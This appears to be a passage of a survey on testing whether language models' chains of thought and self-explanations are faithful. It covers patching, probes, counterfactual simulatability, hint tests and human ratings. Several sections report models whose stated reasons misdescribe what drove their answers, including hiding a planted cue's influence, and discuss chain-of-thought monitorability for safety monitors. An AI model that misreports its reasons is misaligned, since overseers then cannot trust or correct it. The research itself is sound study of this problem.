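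An edit to the text also leaves a visible inconsistency that the model can react to. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text edits with activation patching, which changes the model's internal numbers (its activations) but not the text. Their questions required looking up two to six linked facts about invented words. For the patching test, they copied activations from a run in which the model had stated a different word into the same step of the original run.

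On Qwen3-4B, text edits produced the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases, patching in 76.9%, and patching at random positions in only 11.3%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the steps matter. However, patching the original fact in the prompt worked in only 83% of cases, so the limits of patching may explain some of the gap. By either measure, most of the written steps affected the answer on this task, where the model could not have memorised the facts.

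The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its steps as the questions grew longer. Patching produced the predicted answer in 68% of cases with two facts and 30% with six. Models therefore do not always rely more on their steps when a question is harder.

### How early the answer is available

In the truncation test by Datta and colleagues, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Stopping early could cut about 500 tokens per query while lowering accuracy by 2%.

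Wang and Zhu (2026) report in *The Detection–Extraction Gap* that 52% to 88% of the tokens in a chain of thought come after the answer is already recoverable. They tested five model set-ups on mathematics, science and programming. At each point where they cut off the chain, they let the model continue freely eight times and counted the answer as recoverable if at least six or seven continuations, depending on the model, reached the correct answer.

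"Recoverable" is a weak condition because the model can keep reasoning after the cutoff. Given the first 10% of the chain, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode could recover the answer on 70% of mathematics problems, but when it had to answer immediately, it was right on 34%. For example, when the problem was to compute $1 - 2 + 3 - 4 + \dots + 99 - 100$, all eight continuations reached −50, but the immediate answer was 50.

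Wang and Zhu interpret this as a model knowing the answer before it can say it. A simpler explanation is that the model could still solve the problem from that point. The same model got 82% of the problems right on a first attempt, so it would often succeed after a short opening even if the opening contributed nothing. The earliest cutoff was 10%, and comparing against eight fresh attempts with no opening would settle the matter. The 52–88% figure shows that a model could often have finished from an earlier point, but not that the remaining reasoning was unnecessary.

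In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. These probes are small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The researchers compared the probes with forced answers and with a monitor, another language model that read the chain so far and reported whether it pointed to an answer.

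On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping the reasoning when the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

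This difference between tasks may help explain why Garcia, who worked mainly with multi-step mathematics, found early commitment to an answer in under 5% of cases. Much of the text after an early answer to a recall question may be unnecessary, but we can't assume the same for a hard calculation.

A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, addressed this by altering the activations. Their probe could predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations towards the opposite decision reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The chain of thought then often justified the new decision. This is stronger evidence of early decisions than a stable forced answer, at least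 for decisions about whether to call a tool.

### Giving one model's reasoning to another

A chain can also be tested on models that did not write it. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) asked whether a chain from one reasoning model leads others to the same answer. They used five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One task, with 100 questions, was to calculate a clinical value from a patient's notes. The other was instruction induction, in which a model sees five input-output pairs and must write the instruction that connects them.

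Each model answered without reasoning, with its own chain of reasoning, or with a chain from another model. Pal and colleagues also built combined chains by having two models each propose three short continuations at a time and using a third model to select the least surprising one. Before passing on any chain, they used another language model to remove explicit statements of the answer, which reduces leakage but does not rule it out.

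Consistency is the share of pairs of models that give the same answer. For $n$ models with answers $a_1$ to $a_n$,

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a_j]$$

If three of five models answer 40 and the other two answer 50, four of the ten pairs of models agree, so consistency is 40%. Consistency is 100% if all five give the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

On the medical task, sharing a chain raised consistency from 25% to 66%. On instruction induction, where Pal and colleagues scored similarity of meaning instead of exact matches, it rose from 54% to 62% with combined chains. Accuracy on the medical task changed much less:

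| Source of the reasoning | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | GPT-OSS 20B | QwQ 32B | DAPO 32B | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 | 29 |
| The model itself | 14 | 24 | 43 | 38 | 41 | 32 |
| Nemotron | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 | 23 |
| OpenThinker | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 | 24 |
| GPT-OSS | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 | 39 |
| QwQ | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 | 37 |
| DAPO | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 | 38 |
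| QwQ and DAPO combined | 39 | 37 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 40 |

GPT-OSS scored 43% with its own reasoning but 24% with Nemotron's. OpenThinker's score rose from 24% to 44% when it was given GPT-OSS's reasoning. With 100 questions, differences of a few points could be chance, but these are about 20 points. The stronger models did not reliably detect bad reasoning they were given.

At least 26 of the 66 percentage points of agreement came from shared mistakes. Two models can agree on a correct answer only if both are right, and average accuracy never exceeded 40%, so at most 40% of the pairs could have agreed correctly. High consistency shows that a chain influences the answers of the models that read it, whether or not those answers are correct.

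Training can also raise consistency without raising accuracy. Pal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models on the medical task, then gave their chains to the five original models. With chains from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, consistency rose from 11% to 39%, but those five models' accuracy went from 30% to 29%. With chains from Llama-3.2-3B, consistency rose from 25% to 46% and accuracy from 25% to 44%.

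Fifteen computer science and healthcare researchers also rated chains from four of the set-ups. They tended to prefer chains that produced more consistent answers, though four set-ups are too few to establish a general link. They found GPT-OSS's chains much less clear than DAPO's, even though other models did about equally well with both.

### Teaching a student model

A model that receives a chain can copy a leaked answer. A teaching test prevents this by taking the explanations away before the exam. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues (2022) trained student models to imitate a teacher model and gave them the teacher's explanations only during training. The score is the difference between two students on new questions:

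$$\text{gain} = \text{acc}(\text{trained with explanations}) - \text{acc}(\text{trained without})$$

Here, accuracy means the student's agreement with the teacher. During training, the student already has the teacher's answer to each question, so an explanation that only repeats the answer adds no information. To raise accuracy, an explanation has to help the student with questions it has not seen. Rajani and colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison, using human rationales only in training and gold labels as the target.

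Developers now routinely train smaller student models on chains of thought from larger models, so the students' results are a natural way to score the chains. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought* scores them this way. These students also write their own chains at test time, so they may learn habits of reasoning as well as facts about the task.

Better student performance doesn't prove that the teacher's reasoning was correct. Barez and colleagues cite work in which models trained on random or corrupted traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones. A teaching test therefore needs a third student, trained on shuffled or false explanations of the same length. If that student does just as well, the content of the explanations didn't cause the improvement.

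### Whether a text can explain an answer it did not cause

Barez and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer unless separate tests support it. The 2025 version required a faithful chain to be sound, causally relevant and complete. The 2026 version relaxed the soundness requirement and added that the answer must depend on the stated reasoning.

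Their main theoretical argument is that a language model carries out many computations in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences. In a study they cite, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

They treat some of these failures as more serious than others. They consider a chain that omits a shortcut incomplete but still useful if other tests support it. If a model corrects an error without writing the correction down, its answer may be right even though the written reasoning is wrong. They call a chain "actively misleading" when it hides the influence of a planted hint.

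One reply is that a rationale can be informative without causing the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that reaches a diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the justification against the patient's symptoms and may have good reason to accept the diagnosis. A safety monitor can catch a harmful plan even if only part of it appears in the text. A self-explanation may also help predict a model's later answers, whether or not it caused the first one.

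Barez and colleagues respond that the textbook justification could lead the doctor to trust the model too much and could hide a systematic error in how it matches cases. The disagreement depends on the reader's purpose. A doctor who can verify the stated reasons doesn't need them to be the model's own, but an engineer looking for the cause of a wrong diagnosis needs the model's actual reasons, because correcting the textbook argument would leave the faulty matching in place.

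Another reply is that on hard tasks the written steps are part of the computation. The results for AQuA and GPQA-Diamond support this, but those for ARC Easy and MMLU show that it can't be assumed for easier questions. Barez and colleagues accept that faithfulness may need to be judged task by task. In their survey of 1,000 papers, 14 of the 35 medical papers relied on chains of thought as true accounts of a model's computation, nearly twice the overall rate.

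## Predicting the model's answers to changed questions

A rationale that did not cause an answer may still help a reader predict what the model will do next. Counterfactual simulatability measures this in four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researcher changes the question.
3. A simulator sees the original question and answer and predicts the model's answer to the changed question, once without the explanation and once with it.
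4. The model answers the changed question, which settles whether each prediction was right.

The imaginary model that always chooses the first option justifies "have fun" by writing about good times with friends. If the researcher moves "indigestion" to the front, the model switches to it, but a simulator would probably still predict "have fun", with or without the explanation. The explanation gets no credit because it doesn't improve the prediction. If the model had written "this option came first", the simulator could have predicted the switch.

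An explanation that only repeats the original answer also gets no credit, because the simulator has that answer both with and without the explanation. Unlike in LAS, the simulator predicts an answer the model has not yet given. The explanation can leak that answer only if the original and changed questions are so similar that it answers both.

The test assumes that a model handles similar questions in similar ways. An explanation could accurately describe how the model reached one answer and still lead to a wrong prediction, because the model handled the changed question differently.

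### The first tests on large language models

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply this idea to the free-text explanations of large language models. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. The explanation was sensible, but it would lead a reader to expect the same answer about pork belly, and GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

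For each explanation of an answer from StrategyQA, language models wrote ten changed questions. People then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use them, but "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks, so the researchers would drop the pig question in that case. With $C^*$ as the questions that remain, $h(x')$ as the reader's inference and $o_{x'}$ as the model's actual answer,

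$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*}\mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o_{x'}\right]$$

Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 81% to 84% for GPT-4's, and it made little difference whether a model wrote its explanation before or after the answer. These figures are hard to interpret because nobody predicted the answers without seeing the explanations, and half of yes-or-no questions can be answered correctly by guessing. The content of the explanations clearly mattered, though, because precision fell from 83% to 38% when Chen and colleagues made a model defend the answer it had rejected.

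Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01). Noisy ratings can't explain this, because the plausibility raters agreed with each other much more closely (0.39).

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use an example from Chen and colleagues to show how such a test can mistakenly measure world knowledge. A model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation gives the method and the weight of the pea, but the simulator also has to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs. A wrong prediction may therefore not be evidence against the explanation.

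Chen and colleagues told their readers to fill such gaps with ordinary human knowledge, since checking a model's beliefs for every question would take too long. A model with an odd belief therefore loses marks for answers that are consistent with that belief. For example, a model that classes pigs as non-omnivores can state that omnivores use chopsticks and still answer "no" for pigs without contradicting itself.

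### The gain over having no explanation

Mayne and colleagues added the missing baseline. Their score, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), compares the simulator's accuracy with and without the explanation:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, NSG is $0.09/0.30 = 0.30$, meaning the explanation removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 90% to 93% gives the same score. A negative score means the explanation made predictions worse.

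The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets. Six consist of records about people, such as patients who may have heart disease or employees who may leave their jobs, and the seventh contains moral dilemmas. They turned each record into a short description and a question with two possible answers. The changed question was usually based on another real record that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Using real records avoided the impossible combinations of features that a language model might invent. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions, and five other language models acted as simulators.

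Every model's explanations improved accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which gives an NSG of 11% to 37%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question differently across attempts can't be predicted perfectly. However, the researchers estimated that a perfect simulator could have reached an NSG of 78% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations scored 36%.

A sensible explanation might help whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family:

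| Family of the model being predicted | NSG with its own explanation (%) | NSG with another family's explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

Self-explanations did better than borrowed ones in all five families, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. But the borrowed explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit must come from things any competent model could write, such as which symptoms usually point to heart disease. Even the rest may not require a model to inspect its own workings, because a model that gives age unusual weight when it makes a diagnosis may also mention age more often when it writes about heart disease.

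Explanations also misled all five simulators at once in 5% to 15% of cases. The rate was highest for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B and about 7% for the leading models. In one case, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Under that principle, it should continue whoever is in the road, but it swerved when the men and women changed places. Both choices killed the four men, so the victims' sex predicts them better than the stated principle does. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this dilemma.

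Hidden social bias does not seem to explain most of the misleading cases. When models predicted people's incomes, explanations were more likely to mislead if the changed record had a different education level or occupation, but not if it had a different race, sex or age.

### People as simulators

The simulators in that study were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to changed StrategyQA questions. Each of the 50 original questions had seven changed versions. Language models wrote three of these freely, and the other four followed set patterns, such as adding a fact or replacing "all birds" with "some birds".

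The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, an NSG of only 0.05. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their confidence in their predictions rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The volunteers' notes show how an explanation can make a prediction worse. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. From this, a volunteer inferred that the model would judge police work dangerous and abandoned a correct prediction. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that the volunteer could apply directly to the new question.

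In this study, explanations helped language models much more than they helped people. The weaker of two simulators improved by about 30 points on average and the stronger one by about 15. Both could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but they asked a narrower question: what the explanation implied, rather than what the model would answer.

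### Feature attributions and written rationales

The same test can compare explanations of very different kinds. A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much the model's output changes when a researcher alters that part. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) put such scores into words ("The model mainly relies on the following sentences") and compared them with rationales that the models wrote themselves. The original and changed questions were about the same Wikipedia passage, and GPT-5-mini was the simulator. The table gives the gain, in percentage points, in how often it predicted the model's exact answer:

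| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A quoted sentence was far more useful than a single word, and it was also more useful than the rationales that models wrote after answering. Rewording the evidence to make it more fluent removed most of its value.

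The large gains from chains of thought should be interpreted cautiously. Llama's chains raised the simulator's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama. Leaks may also have returned, with chains giving away answers to the changed questions. One changed question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain for the original question included the statement that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. That statement almost answered the changed question for the simulator, which correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

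### Unusual behaviour in real conversations

The evidence is much less encouraging for unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that finds and investigates such behaviour. A model responds 30 times to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and a second model picks out anything unexpected. An investigating model then edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

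In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the mistake appeared in only one of 30. The original names had apparently led Gemma to the wrong range.

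In the simulatability test, a simulator reads the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. Half of the edits in the test had a substantial effect. The rest had little effect, but the investigator had considered them promising enough to try, so they are hard to rule out.

Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve simulators' predictions over reading the conversation alone. This held for all five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models on the investigator's findings. The new explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones worse, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

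Text descriptions of internal activations did not help either. Opus 4.8 had an AUROC of 0.814 from the conversation alone and 0.808 when it could also consult a natural language autoencoder. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654. Two other tools for reading activations also gave no improvement.

In one conversation, the activation descriptions misled the simulator. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the simulator concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it stopped Gemma from looking up "xqc".

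The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two for only three of 479 edits that had an effect. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. They propose giving such descriptions credit in proportion to the counterfactual predictions they get right. These descriptions earned no credit on a test of that kind.

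When Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, it also found a real counterpart to the imaginary model that picks the first option. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, the model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. The model wrote in its chain of thought that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first in the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only four of 30 responses.

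### From planted cues to ordinary questions

A hint test plants a cue in the prompt, so the same prompt without the cue is also a changed question. Hase and Potts (2026) studied both this kind of change and more ordinary ones in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They trained models to write chains of thought that let a simulator predict the answer to the changed question.

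In the first setting, a prompt might include the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and the simulator had to work out whether the model's answer would differ without it. The score combines the share of swayed answers that the simulator catches (recall) with the share of unswayed answers that it correctly clears (specificity):

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

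A simulator that labels every answer as swayed scores zero. Training raised the score by about 35 points for GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU questions. On a language inference task, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with few false alarms.

In the second setting, a language model wrote related questions, for example by replacing "most" with "least". The same training method raised the simulator's accuracy by only about two points, and not at all on MMLU. On two of the four main datasets, the gain came because the model's answers became easier to predict without the chain.

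The 35 points and the two points are on different scales, so their ratio means little. The ordinary questions were also deliberately hard, because Hase and Potts kept only those on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer. They saw no transfer from one setting to the other, which is more informative than the ratio. Even within the cue setting, gains varied. Training on cues that favoured an option raised Qwen3-235B's score for such cues from 34% to 72%, but training on cues that argued against an option raised its score only from 53% to 57%. A model can do well in the usual cue setting simply by learning to admit that it followed a suggestion, which does not help with questions that contain no suggestion.

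Training on varied changes seems to carry over better. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on CHIVE's experiments to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. They tested the models by asking whether removing a user's stated opinion would change their verdict on a personal dispute. Qwen3-8B answered "yes" every time before training, but afterwards it did so in 82% of the cases where the verdict would change and 9% of those where it would not.

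This prediction was made without a written rationale and did not depend on self-knowledge, since a Llama model trained on the same kind of data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. The small advantage of self-explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study therefore looks less like privileged access.

### Why the studies disagree

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A patient record has a short list of features, an explanation can say which ones matter, and the changed record differs in one or two of them. In a real conversation, the cause of the model's behaviour may be a parameter name or a position in a list, which the model may never mention. CHIVE also looks for surprising behaviour, including mistakes. If Gemma could have explained that the names "max" and "min" were misleading it,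 it would probably have got the range right.

Mayne and colleagues' results varied widely with the questions. With the same models and simulators, average NSG ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes records. In the study with volunteers, the effect of explanations ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of six, depending on how the researchers changed the question.

The choice of simulator also matters, because a weak simulator has more room to improve with an explanation. Mayne and colleagues used small or mid-range models, while Opus 4.8 could already predict many of CHIVE's results from the conversation alone. But ordinary explanations didn't help Karvonen and colleagues' weaker simulators either, so simulator strength can't fully explain why the results differ.

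The baselines without explanations also gave simulators different amounts of information. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the simulator saw only a binary answer, while in CHIVE it saw a full response, which often already contained some of the model's reasoning. Separating these causes would require giving the same simulators both sets of questions, with explanations from the same models.

### Running the changed question instead

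Anyone who wants to know how a model would answer a changed question can ask the model. Karvonen and colleagues accept this objection to their test and say that doing well on it is not useful in itself. They had to bar the simulators from editing prompts, because editing a prompt would have amounted to looking up the answer.

Mayne and colleagues defend the test as a substitute for cases that no one can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently suspected it was being tested. If explanations fail in the cases we can check, we have less reason to trust them in the others. Success would be weaker evidence, because a model that explains its heart disease predictions well might still misreport a motive it had some incentive to hide. They leave that question open.

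A reader also has to know which change to try. CHIVE's investigator typically ran 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, at a cost of one or two dollars. A good explanation of the randomNum mistake would have pointed to the parameter names at once.

However, a capable model may come up with the right idea without an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues described four puzzling behaviours to two older Claude models without mentioning the causes, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found with their autoencoders. For every behaviour, each model named the cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. It is harder to tell which guess is right, and when researchers can run the changed question, the result is better evidence than any explanation.

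## How people rate rationales

Researchers can show people a rationale and ask them to score it, which is quicker than having them predict a model's answers. Sun lists fluency, clarity, coherence, informativeness, factual correctness, redundancy and helpfulness among the usual criteria. Raters' time is expensive, so researchers often have them read only a small sample of a system's output.

Raters have to score the criteria separately because a rationale can do well on one and badly on another. Here are four possible rationales for answering "have fun" to the hamburger question:

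| Rationale | Clear? | True? | Adds information? | Supports the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| While eating a hamburger with friends, people are trying to have fun. | Yes | Yes | No | Only by restating it |
| Hamburgers contain a chemical that makes friends enjoy themselves. | Yes | No | Yes | It would if it were true |
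| Hamburgers are usually made of beef. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A rater can judge whether a rationale is clear from its text alone. To judge whether it adds information or supports the answer, the rater also needs to see the question and the answer, and to judge whether it is true, the rater needs to know the subject.

Raters can judge some criteria with a yes or no. For others, they usually pick a number on a Likert scale, such as one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A scale with an even number of points has no neutral middle, so raters have to lean toward agreeing or disagreeing.

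The wording of the questions also matters. Ratings of a statement such as "I understood the reasoning" only measure whether people feel they understood. *ReTrace* (2025), a study of ways to display long chains of thought, also tested comprehension. Participants had to summarise the model's strategy, find the step at which it became confident and estimate how much of the chain consisted of checking.

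### Agreement beyond chance

If raters disagree about the same rationales, their average score means little. The share of cases on which they agree can be misleading, though, because two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $P_o$ as the observed agreement and $P_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

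Suppose two raters read the same 100 rationales and each accepts 90. They both accept 82, both reject 2 and split over the other 16, so they agree on 84%. Two people who each accepted 90% at random would agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$. Kappa is therefore $(0.84 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.11$. In the bands that *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses, kappa up to 0.20 is slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

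If each rater had accepted only half of the rationales, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 84% would give a kappa of 0.68. A low kappa can therefore result either from careless raters or from a set of rationales that were nearly all good. Researchers can avoid the second cause by including some rationales that they know to be bad.

Better instructions sometimes improve agreement between annotators. For *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), annotators labelled the reasoning in 34 responses from each of two versions of Qwen3-30B. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.29 for the version trained to reason at length and 0.15 for the ordinary one. A revised labelling scheme raised kappa to 0.48 for the reasoning version but only to 0.19 for the ordinary one, whose responses may have contained too little for annotators to judge.

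### What distorts the scores

Raters who like one thing about a text tend to score it higher on everything else, which psychologists call the halo effect. They can judge a rationale to be more truthful because it is fluent. A correct answer can also raise its score, because readers who already know, for example, that friends eat together for fun will fill in a missing step without noticing the gap. Researchers can limit this effect by reporting scores for right and wrong answers separately.

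Raters who don't know the subject can judge whether a rationale is clear but not whether it is true. The rationale that gave the Great Wall of China a length of 1,948 km is clear, and a rater who doesn't know the wall's length would have little reason to mark it down. Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024), in *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, avoided this problem by having people rate rationales about hate speech instead of medical claims, because the medical ones called for professional knowledge. We can therefore learn little from their ratings about medical rationales, where a false statement could do more harm.

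### Do the traces that train models best also suit people?

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested whether the text that is best for training a model is also the easiest for people to follow. Each question listed facts about a person and asked which were true at the same time. The training set had 3,798 questions and the test set had 950.

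They fine-tuned four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on correct answers paired with one of four kinds of text:

- raw chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, kept only if R1 had answered correctly
- summaries of those chains in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the chain and the answer
- short traces that an algorithm built by extracting the relevant facts, which made them correct by design

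The raw R1 chains produced the highest accuracy in all four models except Qwen3-8B. The algorithm's correct traces and a set of deliberately incorrect ones produced some of the lowest accuracies.

The researchers then recruited 100 people online, 25 for each kind of text. Each person read five examples, each with the facts, the question, the model's answer and the reasoning. They rated statements about the reasoning from 1 to 5 and, at the end, rated how hard the work had been.

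| Statement or question | R1 chains | Summaries | Explanations | Algorithm's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The reasoning is consistent with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
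| How frustrated were you? (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The R1 chains got the lowest ratings on every measure of interpretability, and the differences from the other three texts were statistically significant. Their average of about 3.4 is still above the midpoint, so people found them harder to follow than the other texts but not incomprehensible. Bhambri and colleagues describe the scores as medians, but the median of whole-number ratings can't be 4.65, so the scores are probably averages.

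The ratings show signs of a halo effect. The R1 chains scored between 3.33 and 3.46 for clarity, completeness and consistency with the facts, although these are different qualities. All the chains had led to correct answers, so they probably didn't contradict the facts often. Participants may instead have been scoring their overall impression of a long and tiring text. The study also counts the statements about gaps and consistency as measures of "faithfulness", but neither concerns what produced the model's answer.

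The four kinds of text also differ in length and content, so the result does not show that being hard to read makes a text better for training. A trace that only extracts the relevant fact leaves out the search for it, which may be what a small model needs to learn. A fairer test would compare training on the same steps written in clear prose and in confusing prose.

### Separate texts for the model and the user

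Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use chains of thought only to improve the model's performance and should produce explanations for users separately. They point to OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which write a chain of thought, a summary for people to read and a final answer.

This makes sense for an ordinary user. Someone who wants to know which fact determined the answer doesn't need to read R1's false starts, and the people who read summaries were far less frustrated.

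A summary of a chain of reasoning is a new rationale, so it needs its own tests. The model writing the summary could leave out a bad step or hide a contradiction, and this would make the summary easier to read. High ratings would then reflect the summary's prose rather than the reasoning that led to the answer.

Developers also need the original chain to look for errors, and safety monitors need it to look for signs of bad intentions. The chain may not stay readable unless someone tries to keep it that way. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn that changes to training rewards or model architecture could end readable reasoning. Outside researchers already can't read some models' chains. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their legibility study because the companies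 provide only summaries of these models' chains. Summaries would be less of a concern if users could also open the chain and see which passage each summary sentence came from.

### Writing for a set reading level

Instead of summarising a rationale, a developer can ask the model to write for a particular reader. Hsu and colleagues told four language models to explain their answers in three sentences to a sixth-grade, middle-school, high-school or college student. They checked the results with traditional readability formulas, including Flesch Reading Ease:

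$$\text{FRE} = 206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher scores mean easier text. A score above 80 corresponds to sixth grade, 60–80 to middle school, 40–60 to high school and below 40 to college. The crowd worker's sentence about hamburgers has nine words and 16 syllables, so it scores 47, which is high-school level. Replacing "good time" with "bad time" would not change the score, because the formula only uses the number of words, sentences and syllables.

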